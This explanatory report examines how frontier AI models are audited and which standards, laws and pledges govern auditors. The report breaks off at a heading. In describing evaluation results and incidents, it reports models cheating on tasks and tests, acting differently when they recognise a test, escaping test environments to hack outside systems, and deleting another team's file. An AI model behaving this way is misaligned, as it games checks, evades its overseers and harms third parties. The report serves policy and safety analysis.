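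The result also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Testers might rewrite the instructions or give the model more time to reason. A model may look harmless after an afternoon of this work but dangerous after a month. Testers can also overstate a model's abilities by adjusting their instructions to suit the same questions they use for the final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses this by splitting the questions. Testers try things out on two to five of them, refine their methods on 70–80%, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the reported result.

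The wording of the instructions also affects test results. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included finding a published solution online. An assessor who reported the 41.5% pass rate would have greatly overstated the models' hacking skill. Explicit bans on cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some of the instructions meant to stop them.

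Access matters because tests of capabilities and tests of safeguards need different versions of the model. An assessor may need a version with little safety training to find out what a thief could do with stolen weights, but needs the normal safeguards switched on to find out what a customer could do. An assessor who has only the public product may see a model refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but can't tell from the refusal whether the model is capable of explaining it.

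Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, kept the tasks the same but changed the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot.

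A standard can require testers to report any sign that a model detected the test, as the network's guidance recommends. But the guidance warns that a model may be aware of a test without showing it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it isn't aware of being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, so there is reason to do both kinds of testing.

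### Rules on how to conduct an assessment

The heater test in an electrical laboratory has rules for how to run the test, such as how to connect the meter, and a rule for what counts as passing, such as a maximum reading of half a milliampere. Nearly all the published rules for testing frontier AI are of the first kind.

The Frontier Model Forum assigns three functions to outside assessment.

| Function | What the assessor does | What it can miss |
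|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Repeats the developer's tests, or reviews its methods and reasoning | Dangers the developer never thought to test for |
| Robustness | Applies different methods from the developer's, including attacks on the safeguards | Attacks that this particular team didn't think of |
| Supplementation | Designs specialised tests for the developer or adds to its staff | Errors in the developer's safety claims, which it usually doesn't examine |

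A developer that announces "outside experts tested our model" could mean any of these. Supplementation may not be third-party assessment in ISO/IEC's sense, because experts who work under the developer's control are part of a self-assessment. The Forum describes what its members do or are considering, and leaves them to decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply. Its report also describes the weaknesses of each approach. For example, a reviewer who reads only documents learns how the safeguards are supposed to work, but may not learn how they perform under attack.

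The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, has written a stricter standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Its first version dates from December 2025. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and should ideally have access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat their tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. Brundage and colleagues add that under AEF-1, evaluators' pay must not depend on their findings, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

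These conditions help a reader judge whether the tester was free to find and report unfavourable results. Adan and colleagues applied them to a 2025 exercise in which government institutes tested two models in ten languages. Singapore's institute ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya's institute labelled the Swahili answers and wrote the Swahili analysis, but had no documented access to the models. Adan and colleagues concluded that Kenya's part did not meet AEF-1's conditions on independent access and freedom of analysis, though they acknowledged that AEF-1 was written for a different kind of evaluation.

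That conclusion has no bearing on whether the two models were safe, since an evaluation could fully satisfy AEF-1 and find that a model is dangerous. AEF-1 is still useful because a pass from a tester who had no time and no right to publish would be very weak evidence of safety.

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most advanced models (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). This is firmer than the companies' own policies. Anthropic promises outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". But the Code allows exceptions, including when a company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

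The Code also requires that a test's design support its conclusions, that its results hold outside the test, and that another team be able to reproduce them. Reproducibility would help assessors agree, but a reproducible result can still show that a model is dangerous. The Code expects companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access, which leaves companies and evaluators to negotiate what that means.

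While the Code was still a draft, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) argued for compulsory outside assessment, partly because testers have great discretion over their methods. It compared a company that tests its own models to a student who sets and marks their own exam. This is a good argument against self-assessment, but an outside assessor has the same discretion and can use it to please the company that pays for the assessment.

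The government institutes give the most detailed instructions on method. Under their July 2026 guidance, evaluators run several trials of each question, keep full logs and compare automated marks with human ones. The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards, most of the special problems of testing AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, or how to interpret results. For example, an evaluator who followed it could report that a model answered 62% of virology questions correctly, but would have no guidance on whether that score indicates a dangerous capability.

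NIST proposed an even more general standard in 2025, which would help organisations design their own tests without prescribing methods. One reason it gave was the pace of change. That is a good reason not to prescribe test methods, which can become outdated within months, but a weaker reason not to set limits on harm. A company may need new ways to measure how often its agent destroys customers' files, but the rate that customers will tolerate probably changes much more slowly.

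### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier AI company gives. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and typical access | What the auditor still has to assume | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of a model and see a few internal documents | The company's statements are mostly true | $300,000–$600,000 |
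| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the inside of models, incident records, staff interviews | The sampled areas are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
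| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat a sample of the company's own tests and might discover that the company had published only the favourable results. An AAL-3 auditor could determine whether the company had trained another large model without telling anyone.

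The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whether that conclusion is favorable or not. For example, an AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are very poor. If companies start advertising their level, buyers may well misread it as a safety rating, as they did with Common Criteria's assurance levels.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the two higher levels not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. To rule out a secret model, an auditor has to account for all the computing power a company uses, from records the company can't falsify, which is technically difficult to do well. Methods for testing a model without exposing it to theft are also immature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one,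 but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. AAL-4 would even involve destroying sample chips to look for tampering.

Organisationally, AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors, an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself, and funding from someone other than the audited company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Auditors hired by the end of 2026 will therefore probably work at AAL-1 or AAL-2, where they have to assume the company is not deliberately deceiving them.

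### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a standard did set a pass mark, and allowed an AI agent to cheat on no more than 1% of its tasks. An assessor runs the agent *n* times and never catches it cheating. If the runs are independent and the true cheating rate is *p*, the formula for sampling accounts gives a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ for such a clean record. For 95% confidence, the assessor sets that chance to 5%:

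(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 100 clean runs, the assessor can rule out failure rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 clean runs. If one run fails, the assessor needs many more runs to rule out the same rates.

| Rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
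|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The standard would have to set the number of runs in advance. Otherwise a company whose agent fails on run 280 could discard the batch and keep starting over until it gets 299 runs in a row without a failure.

Real results show how much the choice of pass mark matters. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests, which includes how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Among the 20 models tested, the rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Of these four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash would fail with a pass mark of 10%. Gemini 4 Neon would also fail at 5%, and Claude Fable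 5.2 at 1%.

None of the Frontier Model Forum's report, AEF-1, the Code of Practice and the AI Assurance Levels sets a passing rate. An auditor could follow all four when examining Gemini 3.8 Flash and still have no stated grounds for failing it, even though most people would object to an agent that cheats more often than not.

A single maximum rate for all cheating would also be too crude. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example from Gray Swan in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A standard could allow some harmless shortcuts and set a far lower limit for destroying other people's work.

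The formula also doesn't apply directly to Gray Swan's figures, because its runs are not independent. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of its 25 scenarios five times. An agent that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again. In the extreme case, where every run of a scenario ends the same way, the 25 scenarios count as only 25 trials, and even a perfect score would rule out only rates above about 11%. To show a lower rate, an assessor needs more scenarios rather than more repeats.

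Assessors can count only the cheating they detect. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses another AI model to look for cheating in its test records, and treats the results as lower bounds because that model may miss some. NIST gives a similar warning about its own figures. If a detector catches 80% of cheating, an assessor needs about 375 apparently clean runs to show a rate below 1%, rather than the 300 needed with a perfect detector. A standard should therefore require assessors to test their detector on known examples of cheating to measure how much it misses.

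For safeguards, the standard would also have to specify whether its limit applies to each attempt or to each attacker. Gray Swan measures how likely a single attempt is to get a model's help with chemical weapons, and found 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have about a 51% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards and a 95% chance of getting past Neon's. A company that bans users after a few suspicious requests could do much better than these figures imply, so the assessor should test the bans as well as the model.

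### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

No practical number of test runs can settle whether a catastrophe is as unlikely as a company claims, but an outside reviewer can check the company's argument. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has done this several times for Anthropic's reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. METR's first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

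METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a fuller account for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and other materials. METR reviewed versions from February and March 2026 and published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed. It examined what Anthropic had redacted for the public, whether the report gave adequate information and whether the analysis was rigorous. METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but that some parts would have benefited from more analysis.

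METR generally agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, according to an automated summary by PulseAugur. METR was concerned that the model might have recognised some of the tests as tests, which would weaken the evidence that it behaves well, and that some bad behaviour might have gone undetected.

This work is useful, and it is mostly what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation. But Anthropic wrote the claim, and headings such as "analytical rigor" identify what METR examined without setting how much rigour is enough. "Very low" also has no agreed value. One reviewer might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe while another would want one in a million, so they could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the verdict.

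METR's next review shows that it is willing to reject a company's argument. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This doesn't mean that METR considered the risk high, because the conclusion could still be true.

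After a finding like this, a certification body would normally withhold the certificate until the company had fixed the problem. Here, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, and updated its own review to cover the changes. No standard or regulator had specified what a company must do with a model when its reviewer finds the safety argument inadequate.

### Assessors inside the company

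In 2026 METR also began to work inside AI companies, an arrangement that Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They couldn't question the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

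Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, give assessors access similar to that of the company's own risk staff, and produce a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the assessor would state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed embedded assessments and published its own minimum conditions for them.

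Critics worry that assessors who work on site will lose their independence. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a desk and a badge start going for drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to criticise their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The problem is probably manageable, for example by rotating assessors, since banks and nuclear plants also have inspectors on site. Edwards also expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. The rule that assessors must flag important redactions would help, as long as the company can't redact those flags too.

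Even without a standard, Anthropic could fix the vulnerabilities METR found, because demonstrating a vulnerability is enough to show that it exists. If the next assessor finds none, the result will be harder to interpret, as it is when a hired team fails to break into a network. Outsiders will need to know how many known vulnerabilities of that kind the same methods would have caught.

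## Laws and pledges that call for AI auditors

METR reviews Anthropic's safety arguments only because Anthropic allows it to. Other outside checks are becoming harder for developers to avoid. Six leading developers have promised the White House they will hire auditors, Illinois will require some developers to do so from 2028, and the European Commission can now evaluate models itself. These pledges and laws define who is subject to assessment more clearly than they define what a developer must do to pass.

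| Instrument | Who faces assessment | Who carries it out | Criteria | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | An outside auditor the company picks | Whether the company's controls work as intended | A committee of the company's board |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No outside auditor required | The developer's own published framework | The public sees the developer's framework and reports |
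| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | An independent third party, every year from 2028 | The law, which includes a duty to carry out the developer's own framework | The law has rules on reporting and publishing results |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody yet | Auditors on a state register | Standards that working groups still have to write | Depends on who orders the audit |
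| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | The European Commission or experts it appoints | The Act, and in practice mostly the Code of Practice | The Commission |

### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) The accord followed several incidents in which models got out of their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet during a test and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

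The accord is about a page long and has four layers. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. The company must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

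The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so the accord has the same weakness as a SOC 2 report. If a company intends its filter to block half of all requests for hacking help, and the filter blocks 52%, the auditor can truthfully report that it operates as intended.

One phrase in the accord does describe an outcome: companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is more demanding, but a company that tests hacking skills intends its model to attack something. The auditor would need a list of permitted targets that the company wrote before the test. Otherwise, the company could claim afterwards that it intended almost anything the model did.

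The accord is supposed to give customers and the public confidence, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), but the auditor's reports go to the board committee. None of the four layers requires the company to publish them, so a customer may learn only that an audit took place.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and saying it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. He is right about the difficulty, but his remarks fit poorly with an accord that calls for outside auditors. The signatories and the White House also disagree about how much the accord has achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"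 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and a broken promise can be evidence of deception even if the promise was voluntary. Trump left the agency out when he listed the bodies that would deal with misuse of AI. If it did investigate, it could easily establish whether a company had hired an auditor by a given date, but it would struggle to prove that the company's controls were not "robust", the word the accord uses.

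### Auditors in December, standards in January

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists SpaceX in place of xAI.) By 31 December each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and it will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines are voluntary too, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

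Hiring auditors before the standards exist can help expose unclear wording early. People who write standards often don't notice that a word is ambiguous until someone tries to apply it. An auditor could ask two colleagues to assess the same system separately against a draft, then show the company where they disagreed. The draft would be easy to change at that point, whereas the Pentagon is still arguing with its inspector general about wording that has been in force for years.

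An auditor that helps write the criteria will later have to apply them to a client that pays its fees, and that client would naturally prefer standards it already meets. Auditors and clients also usually agree on scope, access and price at the start, before anyone knows what the standards will require. A company that buys three weeks of testing in December may find in February that its standards require three months.

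Companies could keep most of the advantages by having one firm comment on the draft standards, ideally in public, and a different firm do the audit. A gap of one month would then be only a minor flaw.

A bigger problem is that the standards are "internal." If each company writes its own minimum standards, six auditors will use six different sets of criteria, and the company with the weakest standards will pass most easily. The early auditors could contribute much more by testing one shared draft. The companies could write this draft at the regular meetings they agreed to hold under the accord to formulate updated safety standards.

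The board committees may also meet too early. They aim to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so a committee could finish its review before the auditor has tested anything. At its first meeting, the committee will probably have to rely on what management tells it.

The December statement is also worded more loosely than the accord, which calls for an *independent* auditor to assess whether controls work. The statement commits the companies to hire an "external auditor to monitor model safety". An external firm may not be independent, and it can monitor a model for years without reaching a conclusion. The looser wording may just be careless drafting, but a company could use it to justify an undemanding audit.

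The government might still supply common criteria. The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day window to settle how the government should handle AI. The window closes on 12 February 2027. The task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk that covers "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. But the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Criteria issued in February would come after the companies had hired their auditors and adopted their own standards.

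### What the accord leaves out about auditors

The accord doesn't define an auditor, which Desai, head of the assessment firm Schellman, calls a "critical gap". It doesn't specify who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality, and businesses and regulators would not know how much to trust either audit.

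She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships before starting work, apply defined criteria and have their work independently reviewed. Schellman already sells accredited AI assessments, so rules like these would bring it customers and keep out some competitors. Fortune disclosed this interest beside her article. Her argument is still sound, and some of her proposals would also bind Schellman. She also warns against making assessments too expensive for smaller developers.

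Most of her remedies concern the assessor, though. An independent, qualified and well-supervised firm would still have to decide what "operating as intended" means.

Neither the companies nor the White House appears to have answered her publicly. The December statement, which came four weeks after her article, set a date for hiring auditors but did not define independence.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to several matters, including "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". A developer can satisfy that clause by describing a very modest approach. An earlier draft would have required independent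 audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, has much the same structure as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as using the same core template. Under the California and New York laws, the public relies largely on what developers write about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the independent verification Illinois has added.

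Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in early July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duty to hire an auditor begins a year later. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before will then need an annual compliance audit by an independent third party. The law also regulates the auditor's access and how developers report, keep and publish the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), while the accord has no comparable rules on publication.

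The criteria are still weak because each developer must write its own framework, as well as implement, publish and update it. The framework must cover subjects including risk assessment, cybersecurity and internal governance, and an auditor can check whether it covers each one and whether staff follow it. But it is harder to prove that a developer broke a promise to review access to its model weights "regularly" than a promise to review it every 30 days, so the law gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks unless the state or the auditors object.

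The penalties are also low for companies of this size. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit giving moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so a developer might save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. But few large companies would want the publicity, and repeated violations would cost more.

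California is preparing standards for AI auditors and a register of them. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the sponsors of two separate bills agreed in June 2026 to make them work together. Legislators had enacted both by late October, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will establish standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the Coalition's term for AI auditors. AB 1405 sets up a register and prohibits anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

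The two laws work well together if the standards come first. A register without standards would show only that a firm had signed up, which buyers might mistake for proof of competence. Many useful findings about AI models come from people who don't call themselves auditors, such as academics and non-profit testers, and the prohibition could affect them too, depending on what the state counts as an audit.

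Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

Illinois therefore requires audits without detailed criteria for them, while California is writing criteria but does not generally require audits. If California's standards are ready in 2028, an auditor in Illinois could use them, and developers would save money by preparing for one set. Illinois auditors don't have to use those standards, so the two states would be wise to coordinate before the first audits begin.

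The Coalition describes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as the only generally recognised one and expects states to build on it, though ISO/IEC 42001 is an obvious rival. More importantly, neither document sets a pass mark for dangerous models, so the working groups will have to do that themselves, and it is the hardest part. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that there is little agreement about the key risks of AI, and that building tests that measure what assessors want them to remains "notoriously difficult". A working group could reasonably start with requirements that people already know how to test, such as limits on who can access the model weights, and leave dangerous capabilities for later.

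### Congress

A federal law could replace this patchwork with one set of criteria. In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte proposed a bill on AI safety. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, praised it and called for a national standard. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the bill would leave oversight mainly to a federal government that "has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections", as Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

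A company that operates in fifty states has good reason to want one standard, and so do auditors who want their verdicts to be comparable. But if Congress overrode the Illinois law without requiring audits itself, the rules would be more uniform and developers would face less scrutiny than they do now.

Earlier Senate proposals differ on who should write the criteria. The VET AI Act, from Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would have NIST develop voluntary guidelines and specifications for internal and outside assessments. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would instead have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and would bar developers from releasing a system without taking part. NIST knows far more about writing standards, while the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons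 laboratories, has more experience with secret tests and with dangers too sensitive to describe in public.

Either agency would need enough independence to write criteria that the government and the companies might dislike. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence would be a natural place for this work. But according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. The White House has staked its reputation on the accord and might prefer criteria that the signatories can meet.

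By the end of September Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. This is a good reason to keep test methods out of statutes, which Congress can't update quickly, but not to go without a statute altogether. A law could require an audit and assign the criteria to a body that revises them every year.

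### The European Union

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the models behind most chatbots. It can demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself, or "appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf". It can require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can restrict the model or have the provider withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than the penalties in Illinois.

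An expert appointed by the Commission also works for the Commission rather than the developer, unlike an auditor hired under the accord, so the developer can't choose a lenient expert or dismiss a strict one. The Commission receives the expert's findings and has to protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little unless the case ends in a published decision.

The Act gives these experts only general criteria. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", assess and reduce systemic risks, and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Legislators evidently expected standardised protocols to exist by now, but the Act sets no numerical limit on how many dangerous answers a model may give.

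Harmonised standards are supposed to supply this detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requests from a recognised standards body, usually CEN or CENELEC. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The company can choose another method, but then has to show that it works equally well. Makers of toys and machinery have relied on this arrangement for decades because it lets them know in advance how to satisfy a regulator.

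No such standard appears to be available yet for general-purpose models. The draft prEN 18282 concerns high-risk systems. In the meantime, the Code of Practice serves much of the same purpose, and providers that don't follow it must convince the Commission in some other way that they comply.

### Judging an escape from a test

The Commission may soon have to use its powers without a standard to guide it. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly in December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

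Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer is acting in the real world, but the Act uses that phrase for trials that a developer plans, so it fits an accidental escape poorly. The lawyers' argument is also weaker for a model that was already on the market when the company tested it. The Commission will probably have to decide whether the Act applies before it can consider whether the companies took enough care.

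It will then need something to compare their precautions with, and no agreed standard for containing a model during tests appears to exist. The accord's phrase about "unintended ways" describes the failure but not how to prevent it. The SL5 standard would isolate a company's most sensitive work from outside networks, but its first version leaves most defences against escaping models for later. NIST's security catalogue comes closest to a usable rule. One of its controls tells organisations to block network traffic by default and allow only exceptions. A requirement for AI tests could build on it:

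> Before testing a model that can run code, the developer shall block every connection out of the test environment except those on a list that the head of security has approved in writing. The assessor shall run a program inside the environment that attempts to reach 1,000 addresses not on the list, using each network protocol the environment supports. The developer fails if any attempt succeeds.

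Two assessors would nearly always agree on the result, and the test would take less than a day. It would catch an environment carelessly left open to the internet, but not a model that misuses an approved connection, for instance by breaking into the server it is allowed to download software from. To catch that, the developer would need a skilled team to attack the environment from inside with the same tools as the model, and a standard would have to specify how long the team must try.

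A containment standard should also cover what happens after an escape. The US task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". That warning would be easier to enforce with a deadline. California's SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but an agent could do much more damage in that time if the owners of the affected systems don't know about the incident.

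## How detailed AI standards should be, and who should write them

A standard for AI companies should be very specific about limits and about anything that changes slowly, such as who can read a model's weights. It should keep most test methods in a separate document that experts revise often, because those methods can become outdated within months. This split is a compromise, because critics of detailed standards have good arguments.

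### The case against detail

Companies optimise for whatever the assessor checks. If a standard requires an AI agent to resist 30 published attack techniques, the developer can train the agent against those 30 and neglect the rest. The agent's score improves, but a criminal using another technique is as likely to succeed as before. The developer may even become less secure if it moves staff from the dangers they worry about most to the ones that count towards the certificate.

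Standards also take much longer to write than models take to change. The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019, and the final rule took effect five years later. Manheim, Martin and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that a standard written today is unlikely to be sufficient in a year. One of their examples is ChatGPT, which had a new underlying model and could work with images by the end of 2023. They consider that a standard suited to the original version would have been completely insufficient by then. New uses of an existing model can also change its risks. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT got existing text-only models to carry out multi-step plans, a use that the models' auditors had not tested.

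Detailed standards written early can make poor methods hard to remove. Once companies have bought equipment and assessors have trained staff to follow a rule, they have a reason to defend it. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also warns that certifying how assessors work could imply a consensus that doesn't exist. If a government certified one method of testing AI models for dangerous biology skills, buyers would assume that experts agreed on it.

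Assessment costs small firms a larger share of their revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a basic audit of a frontier AI company costs $300,000 to $600,000. That is about 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 30–60% for a start-up that earns $1 million. The British department cites a 2021 survey on Common Criteria, which found that certification took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the cost. If only large companies can afford certification, it also protects them from competition.

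Vague standards also have problems. Brundage and colleagues describe a dilemma in which rigid standards encourage box-ticking, while loose ones encourage companies to look for an assessor who will give the opinion they want. A requirement for "appropriate testing" is too vague to go out of date, but it also gives assessors nothing definite to check.

The objections are also stronger for some requirements than for others. A rule that removes access from idle accounts would have made as much sense in 2022 as it does now, but a list of attack techniques from 2022 would be nearly useless today. A standard for frontier AI can spare small firms by applying only to the largest developers, as the Illinois law does. Optimising for the checklist is the hardest problem to solve, because it can affect any requirement a company knows about in advance.

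### Stable limits and changing tests

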